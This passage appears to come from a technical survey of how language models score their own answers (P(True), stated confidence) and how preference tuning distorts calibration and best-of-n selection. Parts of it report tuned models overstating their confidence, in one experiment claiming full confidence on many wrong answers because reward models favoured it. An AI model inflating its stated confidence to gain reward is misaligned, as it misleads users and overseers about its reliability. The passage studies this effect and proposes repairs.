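Independent errors can thus lower accuracy only to that of a random pick. Accuracy can fall below that only if the errors depend on whether the candidate is right. Even normally distributed errors can do this if they are larger for wrong answers. If right candidates have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, then 62% of the candidates that score above 1 are right, but only 25% of those above 3 and 6% of those above 4. Discrimination is a decent 0.67 and best-of-2 gets 59% right, but with enough candidates the top-scoring one is nearly always wrong.

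Half of the time, the winner in best-of-8 comes from the highest-scoring 8% of the model's possible answers, and the winner in best-of-64 comes from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that if average quality never falls as the score rises, best-of-n accuracy never falls as n rises. They found that the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in six of 65 combinations of task and reward model, all six in code generation.

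### Where the calculation stops applying

Real scores usually have more than two levels. Iyengar's general formula has the same limit, the precision of the highest level any candidate reaches, but at small n the lower levels also matter. A model that usually writes 85 and occasionally 95 could therefore do well or badly, depending on which answers get the 95.

The formula also applies only if the model samples the candidates independently and scores them one at a time. If it writes all eight in one response, it could avoid repeating itself, and they would no longer be independent. The values of p, a and b must also be for a single question. In the 80/20 mixture of informative and biased scores, the average values of a and b are 0.58 and 0.32, and with these the formula predicts 64.4% at large n instead of the true 67.7%. Averaging p can cause much larger errors, as it did with the trivia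 questions. In Iyengar's data, the average solve rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH problems implies that ten attempts include a correct one 96% of the time, but the measured figure is 61%.

Inflation is harmless only when the same curve applies to every candidate for a question. But training could raise the score of a fluent wrong answer more than that of a hesitant right one. Swapping the inflated scores of Glasgow and York, for example, gives York 0.82 and Glasgow 0.76. The average score is still 0.67 and one answer in four is still right, so the model is as overconfident as before, but best-of-4 now returns York, which is wrong.

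## P(True) in Anthropic's 2022 models

The experiments that introduced P(True) mostly used models with no preference tuning, so they show how well a self-score can work before that training distorts it. Kadavath and colleagues studied four of Anthropic's language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had pretrained each on 850 billion tokens, about a tenth of them code, and had not trained the models further. A brief side experiment used a preference-tuned model but did not measure P(True).

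### From multiple choice to true or false

The method grew out of a result on multiple-choice questions. When a question listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter, the larger models' probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those options were right. The layout mattered because a model that favors George Washington would otherwise split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, and the probability of any one wording would not reflect its confidence.

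Picking a letter only requires comparing the options, however. Kadavath and colleagues first tested whether the models could judge an answer by itself by replacing the last option with "none of the above". This made accuracy and calibration much worse on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against the new option. They then showed the models one proposed answer at a time and had them choose between (A) True and (B) False. For each question in BIG Bench, a broad collection of tasks, they tested the right option and one random wrong option this way. The largest model was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes.

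P(True) applies the same question to an answer that the model has just sampled, and the score is the probability of "(A)". Programs can use that probability directly or normalize it. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, divide the probability of the "true" letter by the total for both letters, which excludes whatever the model gave to other tokens. The two versions can rank candidates differently. If one candidate gets 0.60 for True and 0.05 for False, and another gets 0.62 and 0.30, the second has the higher raw score, but the first leads by 0.92 to 0.67 after the division. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) compares several such versions and notes that some newer models begin their reply with formatting or a thinking marker. A program that reads only the first token would then miss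 the letter.

### Worked examples and comparison samples

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on five tasks. Three have short answers: TriviaQA, Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) and arithmetic, which ranged from single-digit sums to problems like 622 × 363 − 596. The other two need long answers. HumanEval requires Python functions, which are checked by running tests, and GSM8K requires fully worked solutions.

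In the setting Anthropic's researchers called zero-shot, the model saw a fixed prompt with six worked examples, three true and three false, that didn't come from the task being tested. This was the first prompt they tried, and they didn't refine it. P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. On arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 0.5. Even so, the 52-billion-parameter model's scores differed noticeably between right and wrong answers.

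In the 20-shot setting, the prompt contained twenty random examples from the same test. This made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved the AUROC much less. A likely reason is that the examples show the model roughly how often answers of this kind are right. This would let it move all its scores up or down together, which does not help best-of-n.

Showing the model more of its own answers helped more. The program sampled five answers to the question and then asked about one of them, with a prompt along these lines:

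> Question: Which UK city was the first European City of Culture? Some ideas: York, Glasgow, York, Liverpool, York. Possible answer: Glasgow. Is it (A) True or (B) False?

Showing the model comparison samples alongside the proposed answer significantly improved self-evaluation on the three short-answer tasks, but helped less on the two long-answer tasks, HumanEval and GSM8K. Combining twenty examples with comparison samples gave the best Brier score on every task, though the fixed prompt seemed better at picking out correct answers on the long-answer tasks.

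Kadavath and colleagues compare the method to a majority vote. If the model is in effect counting how often each answer appears, that would explain the weaker results on long answers, since two programs or two written solutions rarely match word for word. P(True) would also favor a wrong answer that appears often, as a majority vote does. York appears three times in the list above and Glasgow once, so the extra samples would probably raise the score of York, the wrong answer. For best-of-n, a simple vote might then provide much of the same gain as comparison samples.

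### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

Many of the wrong options in a multiple-choice test are easy for a model to reject because someone else wrote them, whereas it already found its own wrong answers plausible. If a model has learned a false association between York and the title, it will tend both to write "York" and to accept it afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues describe such samples as lying close to the model's decision boundary, and add that the model may be overconfident about what it wrote.

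In one test, models of each size judged answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model was judging. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers. Smaller models' answers may be easier to sort partly because small models are right mainly on easy questions, so a judge can get a high pooled AUROC by recognizing those questions.

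The 2022 models had no reliable way to distinguish their own text from other text in the prompt. Chat models do, because their input marks which messages came from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight chat models by putting the same answer in the user's message and in the assistant's, using each of the four options to MMLU questions. P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, with differences ranging from 7 points for the larger Qwen3 model to 31 for the smaller Gemma 3. Since the wording was identical, the increase can't come from the answer being more plausible.

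In best-of-n, the model writes all the candidates, so an equal boost for authorship would raise their scores without changing their ranking. Plausible mistakes are a more serious problem because they bring wrong candidates' scores close to or above those of right ones. This can happen even in a model with no preference tuning.

### Filtering answers across questions

Kadavath and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5 to the accuracy of all answers. The answers above 0.5 were substantially more accurate, and the gap grew with model size. Larger models also write better answers, which should leave fewer obvious mistakes to catch, so the researchers conclude that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them.

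This comparison is more informative than the Brier score for the smaller models. Those models got almost every HumanEval problem wrong, so a P(True) near zero for every answer would give them an excellent Brier score without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But the 0.5 cutoff only works if the scores are roughly calibrated. When almost all arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, the filter would have kept nearly all of them, whereas best-of-n could still have used any differences in their scores.

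Filtering can also raise accuracy by discarding hard questions entirely, while best-of-n has to return an answer to every question. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, where best-of-8 gained nothing, keeping only answers that score above 0.5 would raise accuracy from 50% to 95%.

In another experiment in the same work, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They made the training labels by sampling 30 answers to each question and checking them. On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) from the 52-billion-parameter model separated questions that the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) reflects the difficulty of the question and doesn't depend on the answer, so it can't help to choose among candidates.

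P(IK) also seems to largely measure how hard a question is for models in general. On 1,476 TriviaQA test questions, exactly one of two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data answered correctly. On the questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 0.46 and the second model's was 0.41. On the questions that only the second got right, the first model's average was 0.41 and the second's was 0.48.

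P(True) depends on the answer as well as the question, so it could do better than P(IK) at choosing among candidates. The pooled results don't show how much better, because they don't separate recognizing an easy question from recognizing a right answer. Kadavath and colleagues did not use P(True) to choose one of several answers to the same question, so their results support using it as a filter but don't show how well it works for best-of-n selection, even in models without preference tuning.

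### One temperature for a preference-tuned model

The side experiment used models that Anthropic had tuned from the same pretrained models to be helpful and harmless. The tuning followed *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), whose method is much like the one used for InstructGPT. At first the tuned models looked very poorly calibrated. This didn't surprise Kadavath and colleagues, since this kind of training tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. A single adjustment, the same for three different evaluations, largely fixed the calibration.

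The adjustment raised the temperature T, which controls how concentrated a model's probabilities are, from 1 to 2.5. This replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others would then give 0.675 to the first and 0.108 to each of the rest. The same option remains the most likely, but the model appears much less certain.

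If preference tuning changed P(True) by the reverse of this adjustment, best-of-n would still choose the same answer. With only two options, the adjustment divides the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 2.5, so the reverse multiplies them by 2.5. Scores of 0.90 and 0.95 would become 0.996 and 0.9994, which are very close together but still in the same order.

The experiment doesn't establish this, for several reasons. It measured probabilities for options that the test supplied, as letters in one prompt, and didn't test P(True) on answers that the tuned model had written. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the order survived. Consider two ways in which a tuned model could end up giving 0.97 to its favorite option and being right only 67.5% of the time:

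- The pretrained model gave the same option 0.675 and was right 67.5% of the time. Tuning raised the probability and left the order alone.
- The pretrained model gave its favorite 0.97 and was right 97% of the time. Tuning kept the probabilities equally concentrated but often moved the highest one to a wrong option.

With T = 2.5, both models become calibrated, so a calibration curve can't show that only the second has become worse at choosing. Comparing accuracy before and after tuning would help show this, but only for options the model didn't write itself.

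One temperature may not suit every answer either. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* predicts a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF doesn't distort all of a model's predictions equally. Using different temperatures for different candidates can change their order. If York has a P(True) of 0.95 and needs T = 3, while Glasgow has 0.90 and needs T = 1.5, the corrected scores are 0.73 and 0.81, so best-of-n returns Glasgow instead of York.

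Kadavath and colleagues find the result encouraging, but warn that more intensive reinforcement learning could distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature would not fix. They also note that their work is limited by its focus on pretrained models, and expect that some of their methods may work less well after tuning. Later tests support this in some settings. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) from three recent models separated right from wrong answers about tables with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61.

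## Token probabilities and stated confidence in preference-tuned chat models

Kadavath and colleagues could read every token probability because they worked at Anthropic, which owned the models. Outside researchers who studied commercial chat models in 2023 often saw only the text. Tian and colleagues therefore compared ways to derive a confidence from a model's written output, using five preference-tuned models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the open-weight Llama-2-70B-Chat. These models are now several generations old, so the exact figures matter less than how the methods compare.

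### Ways of getting a confidence

The questions came from three sets: 1,000 from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, since exact matching would have marked many correct paraphrases wrong. The main methods were:

- **Answer frequency.** The model answers ten times. The most common answer counts as its answer, and the share of samples that agree is the confidence.
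- **"Is True".** The model answers once and then says whether that answer is true. The confidence is the share of "True" replies when the question is repeated.
- **Stated guesses.** In one response, the model writes one, two or four guesses with a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability counts as its answer.
- **Stated guesses in two rounds.** The model first gives only its guesses, and a second message asks for the probabilities.

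When the model gives four guesses, it is in effect doing best-of-4 selection by its own stated confidence, although the guesses aren't independent because it writes them together.

Tian and colleagues measured how well confidence ranks answers by the area under a curve of selective accuracy against coverage. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers when it answers only those on which it is most confident, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on that share. The area is the average selective accuracy over all levels of coverage. They label it AUC in their tables, but it isn't AUROC. When confidence is uninformative, AUROC is 0.5 for any model, while the selective-accuracy area equals the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the area is 0.80 with uninformative confidence and 0.98 with a perfect ranking. For one that is right 40% of the time, the values are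 0.40 and 0.77. An area below 0.5 on a hard question set therefore doesn't show that the ranking is backwards, and a method can raise the area just by producing better answers.

### GPT-3.5

Each cell gives the ECE (lower is better) and then the selective-accuracy area (higher is better).

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | 0.140 / 0.869 | 0.256 / 0.752 | 0.451 / 0.418 |
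| "Is True" | 0.164 / 0.826 | 0.312 / 0.677 | 0.470 / 0.384 |
| One stated guess | 0.068 / 0.879 | 0.234 / 0.744 | 0.389 / 0.545 |
| Two stated guesses | 0.050 / 0.894 | 0.132 / 0.766 | 0.361 / 0.485 |
| Four stated guesses | 0.054 / 0.896 | 0.065 / 0.763 | 0.203 / 0.455 |
| One guess, probability in a second round | 0.131 / 0.855 | 0.340 / 0.677 | 0.431 / 0.483 |

On TriviaQA, switching from "Is True" to four stated guesses cut the ECE by two thirds but raised the area only from 0.826 to 0.896. On SciQ, the same switch cut the ECE by almost four fifths and raised the area from 0.677 to 0.763, only 0.011 higher than with answer frequency. On TruthfulQA, asking for four guesses instead of one nearly halved the ECE but lowered the area from 0.545 to 0.455.

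The last row is the closest to best-of-n, where the model scores an answer it has already written. In that row, stated confidence mostly loses its advantage, and on SciQ it was worse than answer frequency on both measures. Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of making several guesses to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. A best-of-n program that asks about one candidate at a time gives the model no alternatives to consider.

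Calibration can improve considerably without better ranking. In one test, GPT-3.5 chose among expressions such as "likely" and "almost certain", and a survey of people supplied the probability for each. Tian and colleagues then kept the same prompt but replaced the survey's values with the accuracy they had measured for each phrase on other questions. On TruthfulQA, the ECE dropped from 0.306 to 0.125, while the area went from 0.503 to 0.492.

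The "Is True" row probably understates what P(True) can do, because counting replies makes the score coarse. Ten replies allow only eleven scores, and GPT-3.5's replies seem to have produced only a few of them. If every score were 0 or 1, the ECE and the Brier score would both equal the share of answers with the wrong score, and temperature scaling would have no effect, because it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The reported figures are close to what this would produce. On SciQ, the ECE was 0.312 before temperature scaling and 0.309 after it, and the Brier score was also 0.309. The other two question sets show the same pattern.

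GPT-3.5 probably gave the same reply nearly every time. In best-of-n selection, its replies would have given each answer one of only two scores, leaving many ties. Token probabilities could have broken some of those ties.

### Better calibration with a worse ranking

The other models make the gap between calibration and ranking clearer. This table compares answer frequency with four stated guesses on SciQ.

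| Model | ECE | Selective-accuracy area |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.752 → 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.820 → 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.786 → 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.762 → 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.707 → 0.648 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than answer frequency for all five models, but the area was lower for four of them. Part of that drop may come from the answers themselves, since the most common of ten samples is usually more accurate than a single response. Answer frequency also needs ten times as many samples. Still, a developer who chose between the two scores by ECE would pick stated confidence for all five models, and for Claude 1 and Llama-2-70B-Chat that would probably be the wrong choice for ranking. Neither measure compares candidate answers to the same question, so both provide little direct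 evidence about best-of-n.

### Models before and after tuning

None of this shows that preference tuning caused the overconfidence, which would take a comparison with the same model before tuning. The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which has two calibration plots for multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The pretrained model's confidence in the option letters closely matched its accuracy, and the match was clearly worse after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites this result to support the general claim that tuning harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

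Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B. The chat version's answer probabilities generally had a higher ECE and a smaller selective-accuracy area, so tuning probably did more than inflate the probabilities. They reported these results in a bar chart without numbers.

Later studies of open-weight models found that the effect of tuning on calibration depends on how it is measured. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and tuned versions of seven models on multiple-choice tasks. When they summed the log-probabilities of the words in each option, ECE went down after tuning in some cases, such as OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. When they instead used the probability of the option's letter and static calibration error, which checks the probabilities of all the options,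 not just the top one, calibration got worse for every model on every task.

The tuned versions in these comparisons had usually been through several kinds of training. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the stages separately for LLaMA-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions harmed calibration, and synthetic examples harmed it more than an equally large but more varied set written by volunteers. PPO against a reward model added no significant harm. This is evidence against blaming preference tuning, but it is weakened by the use of LoRA for PPO. LoRA trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original weights alone, and Zhu and colleagues' earlier tests had found that it limits the harm to calibration.

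*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) reports a similar result. It compares the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA with Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared. One proposed cause of tuned models' overconfidence is that training mixes up two kinds of uncertainty, so that learning to reply in the expected format, a single letter, also makes the model more certain about which letter to choose.

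Overconfident probabilities can still rank answers. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* covers 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. All were miscalibrated, but the models that did well on the questions gave lower probabilities to their wrong answers than to their right ones. More accurate models separated the two better, but accuracy did not correlate with expected calibration error (ECE), so ECE is a poor guide to how well a model's probabilities sort right answers from wrong ones.

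*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar split for token entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. RLHF had compressed the entropy into a narrow range, which harmed its calibration but preserved its ranking of answers. That ranking was weak, with an AUROC of 0.599. Fitting a simple curve to the scores cut the ECE from 0.182 to 0.021 but could not improve the ranking.

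### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose an explanation specific to preference tuning. Suppose that people prefer answer w to answer l for a prompt x. After tuning, the model tends to favor w more strongly than people did:

π(w|x) ÷ [π(w|x) + π(l|x)] > P(people prefer w to l)

Here π is the probability that the tuned model gives to an answer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

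The usual training objective makes the inequality likely. RLHF maximizes reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the log-odds of w over l equal their starting value plus the difference in reward divided by β. In the standard model of preferences, that difference in reward is the log-odds that people prefer w. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and 70% of people prefer w, which is log-odds of 0.85. With β = 1, the tuned model would also choose w over l 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the log-odds become 8.5, and the model would choose w 99.98% of the time. DPO has the same optimum. Training usually stops well before the optimum, so actual models would be less extreme.

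Dividing log-odds by β works like lowering the temperature, so collapse alone would inflate probabilities in the way that Kadavath and colleagues corrected with a single temperature. The division preserves the order of the preferences, including any mistakes. If 60% of people prefer a fluent wrong answer, dividing the log-odds by β = 0.1 gives that answer a probability of 98%.

Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they measure calibration and don't compare the models' probabilities with actual human preference shares. They describe the four models they tested as tuned with DPO or RLHF, but one is a version of Vicuna, whose developers used supervised fine-tuning, so preference collapse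 can hardly explain its overconfidence. They also chose models with notably poor calibration and left out Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was fairly well calibrated.

Their fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is ordinary supervised training on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the target. Both columns show percentages on 2,000 held-out questions from the same sources.

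| Model | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.53 → 2.39 | 62.3 → 64.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.22 → 3.79 | 43.4 → 44.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.55 → 5.44 | 62.1 → 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.10 → 6.51 | 63.3 → 65.1 |

The ECE fell from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 6.0–11.3% and did not change accuracy. Picking the most probable letter is a kind of best-of-4 selection among options that the test supplies, and its accuracy rose by one to four points as ECE fell roughly three- to eightfold. The accuracy gain probably comes from training on correct answers, which can change how the model ranks the options, rather than from better calibration.

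Xiao and colleagues also define a threshold for such a repair, the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below this threshold can become calibrated without losing accuracy, but a model above it faces a trade-off between the two. In one test, they trained a model only to reduce its ECE, and it drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% of its answers right.

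### P(True) before and after tuning

All of these comparisons use the probabilities of answers or option letters. No published experiment seems to measure P(True) in the same model before and after RLHF or DPO on human preferences. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) computed P(True) for base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but its aim was to compare methods of detecting errors. For the tuned Mistral and Llama models respectively, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.66 and 0.73 on TriviaQA, and 0.48 and 0.62 on mathematics problems. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations at the answer's own tokens reached 0.85 and 0.83 on TriviaQA, and 0.92 and 0.95 on mathematics. The tuned models' activations evidently contained information about their errors that P(True) didn't capture.

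Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) come closest to a before-and-after test in *Know When You're Wrong*. They asked a model "Is this answer correct?" and divided the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". On TriviaQA, this score had a pooled AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 for each of five open-weight chat models, despite an ECE between 0.18 and 0.41. The division matters a lot for some models. For Gemma-3-4B, it raised the AUROC from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.78.

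Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further on the same questions, separately using DPO, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method related to PPO, and its reward here was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each cell gives the pooled AUROC of P(True), followed by its ECE.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
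| Before further training | 0.773 / 0.069 | 0.829 / 0.255 | 0.863 / 0.158 |
| After DPO | 0.629 / 0.047 | 0.851 / 0.172 | 0.850 / 0.123 |
| After GRPO | 0.799 / 0.052 | 0.869 / 0.191 | 0.886 / 0.150 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.897 / 0.030 | 0.908 / 0.050 | 0.924 / 0.066 |

On GSM8K, DPO lowered the ECE, but the AUROC also dropped, from 0.773 to 0.629. The model answered about 94% of these problems correctly, so scores near 1 for almost every answer look well calibrated. On TriviaQA, both measures improved. Supervised fine-tuning did best throughout, but it was trained directly on examples of right and wrong self-assessments.

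Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by P(True). On TriviaQA before the extra training, the average score in each of the top six groups rounded to 1.000, yet accuracy rose steadily across those groups from 45% to 94%. The compressed scores still ranked the answers through differences too small to show in three decimal places, which would have been lost if the model had written its score as a whole number.

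After DPO, much of that fine ranking was gone. Accuracy in the top four groups was 88%, 87%, 90% and 88%. With retrieved documents, it was around 94% in the fifth to eighth groups but fell to 90% and 88% in the two highest, where the original model had reached 96% and 97%. That drop is a bad sign for best-of-n, which returns only the highest-scoring answer. Part of the poorer ranking may come from the program reading only the 20 most likely tokens. If "No" isn't among them, P(True) becomes exactly 1 and the answers tie.

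This is not a clean test of preference tuning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, so the "before" model was itself tuned. The DPO pairs also didn't come from human preferences. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the preferred answer was correct and the rejected answer was an empty string. For the self-assessment questions, the preferred answer was the right verdict and the rejected answer was the wrong one, which is training that ordinary preference tuning doesn't include. The AUROC is pooled over questions, so some of the changes could reflect how well the model recognizes hard questions.

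A cleaner test looks feasible. Xiao and colleagues measured the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu as a pretrained model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after DPO, so versions from every stage exist. Someone could compute P(True) at each stage for the same candidate answers to each question. Because the answers would stay the same, any change in within-question discrimination would come from the scores.

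## The same models' stated confidence before and after preference tuning

Comparing a pretrained model with its chat version mixes the effects of several kinds of training. A better test of preference tuning compares a supervised fine-tuned model with the same model after PPO or DPO. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2025) did this for stated confidence with two pairs of published models: Llama-3-8B before and after PPO, and Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and then stated its confidence from 0 to 10.

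Before preference tuning, the scores were spread over much of the scale. After tuning with either PPO or DPO, most were in the top bins. The same shift appeared on five other question sets. On a scale with only eleven values, such a shift produces ties, which best-of-n has to break at random.

### Identical answers with different confidence

Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models cause the shift. They tested this on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and put a random score at the end of each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. Reward models then compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score, so any consistent preference had to come from the score.

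The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model made the choice described.

| Model | Better answer over worse, no confidence shown | High-confidence copy of the better answer | High-confidence copy of the worse answer | Worse answer with high confidence over better answer with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92 | 97 | 87 | 59 |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83 | 97 | 94 | 52 |
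| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75 | 60 | 59 | 36 |

Tulu-2-DPO-7B isn't a separate reward model, but DPO implies a reward for any answer, which depends on how much training raised that answer's probability.

Leng and colleagues tested fifteen models, and all of them preferred the high-confidence copy, in 56% to 97% of cases for the better answers and 55% to 94% for the worse ones. The bias was weaker without the instruction that explains the confidence scale. ArmoRM then chose the high-confidence copy only 61% of the time for better answers and 53% for worse ones, and StableLM-2-12B-chat mostly preferred low confidence. But a program has to ask for a stated confidence to get one, so the results with the instruction are probably more relevant.

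During PPO, a reward model with this bias would give the answering model a higher reward for writing 10 than for writing 3, almost regardless of whether the answer is good. Since the scale stops at 10, the scores of right and wrong answers would both end up near 10. In the two-level score described earlier, a and b would both approach 1.

The same bias could harm best-of-n selection with a reward model. ArmoRM picked the worse answer in 8% of pairs when neither answer included a confidence score, but in 59% when the worse one had high stated confidence and the better one low. A program that collects stated confidence with each candidate answer should therefore delete it before a reward model scores the answers. The test somewhat overstates the risk, because real candidates rarely have such a large confidence gap in favor of the worse answer.

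### Ranking before and after PPO

Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, starting from supervised versions of each. For ordinary PPO, they used 20,480 prompts without adding a request to state confidence. In another run, they added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the unmodified reward model also scored the confidence stated in those answers.

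The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it reasoned step by step before answering. Each cell gives the pooled AUROC of stated confidence (Leng and colleagues label it AUC), followed by the ECE. In Object Counting, the model counts the objects a question mentions. Professional Knowledge combines four MMLU subjects, including law and medicine.

| Question set | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests |
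|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.514 / 0.437 | 0.523 / 0.257 | 0.504 / 0.255 |
| SciQ | 0.650 / 0.094 | 0.676 / 0.086 | 0.545 / 0.127 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.616 / 0.193 | 0.629 / 0.177 | 0.562 / 0.265 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.575 / 0.444 | 0.585 / 0.473 | 0.592 / 0.554 |
| Object Counting | 0.510 / 0.455 | 0.502 / 0.365 | 0.500 / 0.337 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.557 / 0.464 | 0.561 / 0.431 | 0.522 / 0.550 |

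Stated confidence ranked answers poorly even before PPO. Leng and colleagues tested both models on all six question sets, with step-by-step reasoning and with direct answers, for 24 combinations in all. Before PPO, the AUROC never exceeded 0.65, and it was below 0.55 in ten combinations. Tuning therefore had little ranking ability to reduce in these small models, and the results can't show how it would affect a model whose stated confidence started out informative.

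Ordinary PPO barely changed the AUROC, which rose slightly on five of the six sets. The ECE fell on five sets, but often because the model got more answers right. The average stated score can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% while the ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. The sums are 0.985 and 0.996, so the model probably wrote 10 for nearly every answer before and after PPO, and the ECE fell because more of those answers were right.

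PPO with confidence requests did more damage. AUROC was 0.545 on SciQ, against 0.676 after ordinary PPO, and 0.562 on CommonsenseQA, against 0.629. On Object Counting, accuracy was 66.3% and ECE was 0.337, which add up to exactly 1, and AUROC was exactly 0.5. These results would occur if the model gave every answer a confidence of 10. The same pattern appears on GSM8K when the model had to answer without reasoning. Only 10.5% of its answers were right, so it apparently claimed full confidence in about 1,180 of its 1,319 answers, all of them wrong.

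These figures are pooled, but as a rough guide, suppose within-question discrimination on SciQ had the same values. On questions where a single attempt is right half the time, best-of-2 would then get 58.8% with the scores from ordinary PPO and 52.3% with the scores from PPO with confidence requests. The gain over a single attempt would fall from 8.8 points to 2.3.

For Mistral-7B, adding confidence requests changed the AUROC by less than 0.02 on every set when the model reasoned step by step. Leng and colleagues report training Mistral more gently than Llama3-8B, with a fifth of the learning rate and five times the starting penalty for moving away from the original model. Ordinary PPO raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy only from 57.9% to 58.0%, so there may have been too little training for much crowding to develop.

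DPO also had small, mixed effects on ranking. With step-by-step reasoning, the AUROC rose on four of six sets for Llama3-8B and fell on five of six for Mistral-7B, never by more than 0.06.

The reward model's bias explains the results of PPO with confidence requests better than it explains the original shift in the published models. Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so ordinary training gives a reward model few chances to reward a written 10. It may still reward confident wording, as Fein and colleagues found, and the answering model may then become more confident in its numerical scores too. Preference collapse could also contribute. Leng and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

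### Two repairs to PPO

Leng and colleagues' first remedy, PPO-M, changes the reward model before PPO begins. They take an existing reward model and train it further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, attaching both a high and a low confidence to each. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

Here R is the reward for an answer with the stated confidence attached, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference in reward to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model gives the better answer a higher reward with high confidence attached and the worse answer a higher reward with low confidence attached. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 pairs from each of twelve public datasets. Where the data included quality scores, they kept only pairs with a clear difference, because otherwise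 the training might penalize confidence in an answer that was just as correct as its rival.

The extra training mostly had the intended effect on the Llama reward model. Before it, the model preferred the high-confidence copy for 97% of the better answers and 94% of the worse ones. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 38%, so the model now distinguished good answers from bad ones when it rewarded confidence, though far from perfectly.

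PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score. It first removes the confidence from the answer, so that the reward model can't see it, and then adjusts the reward:

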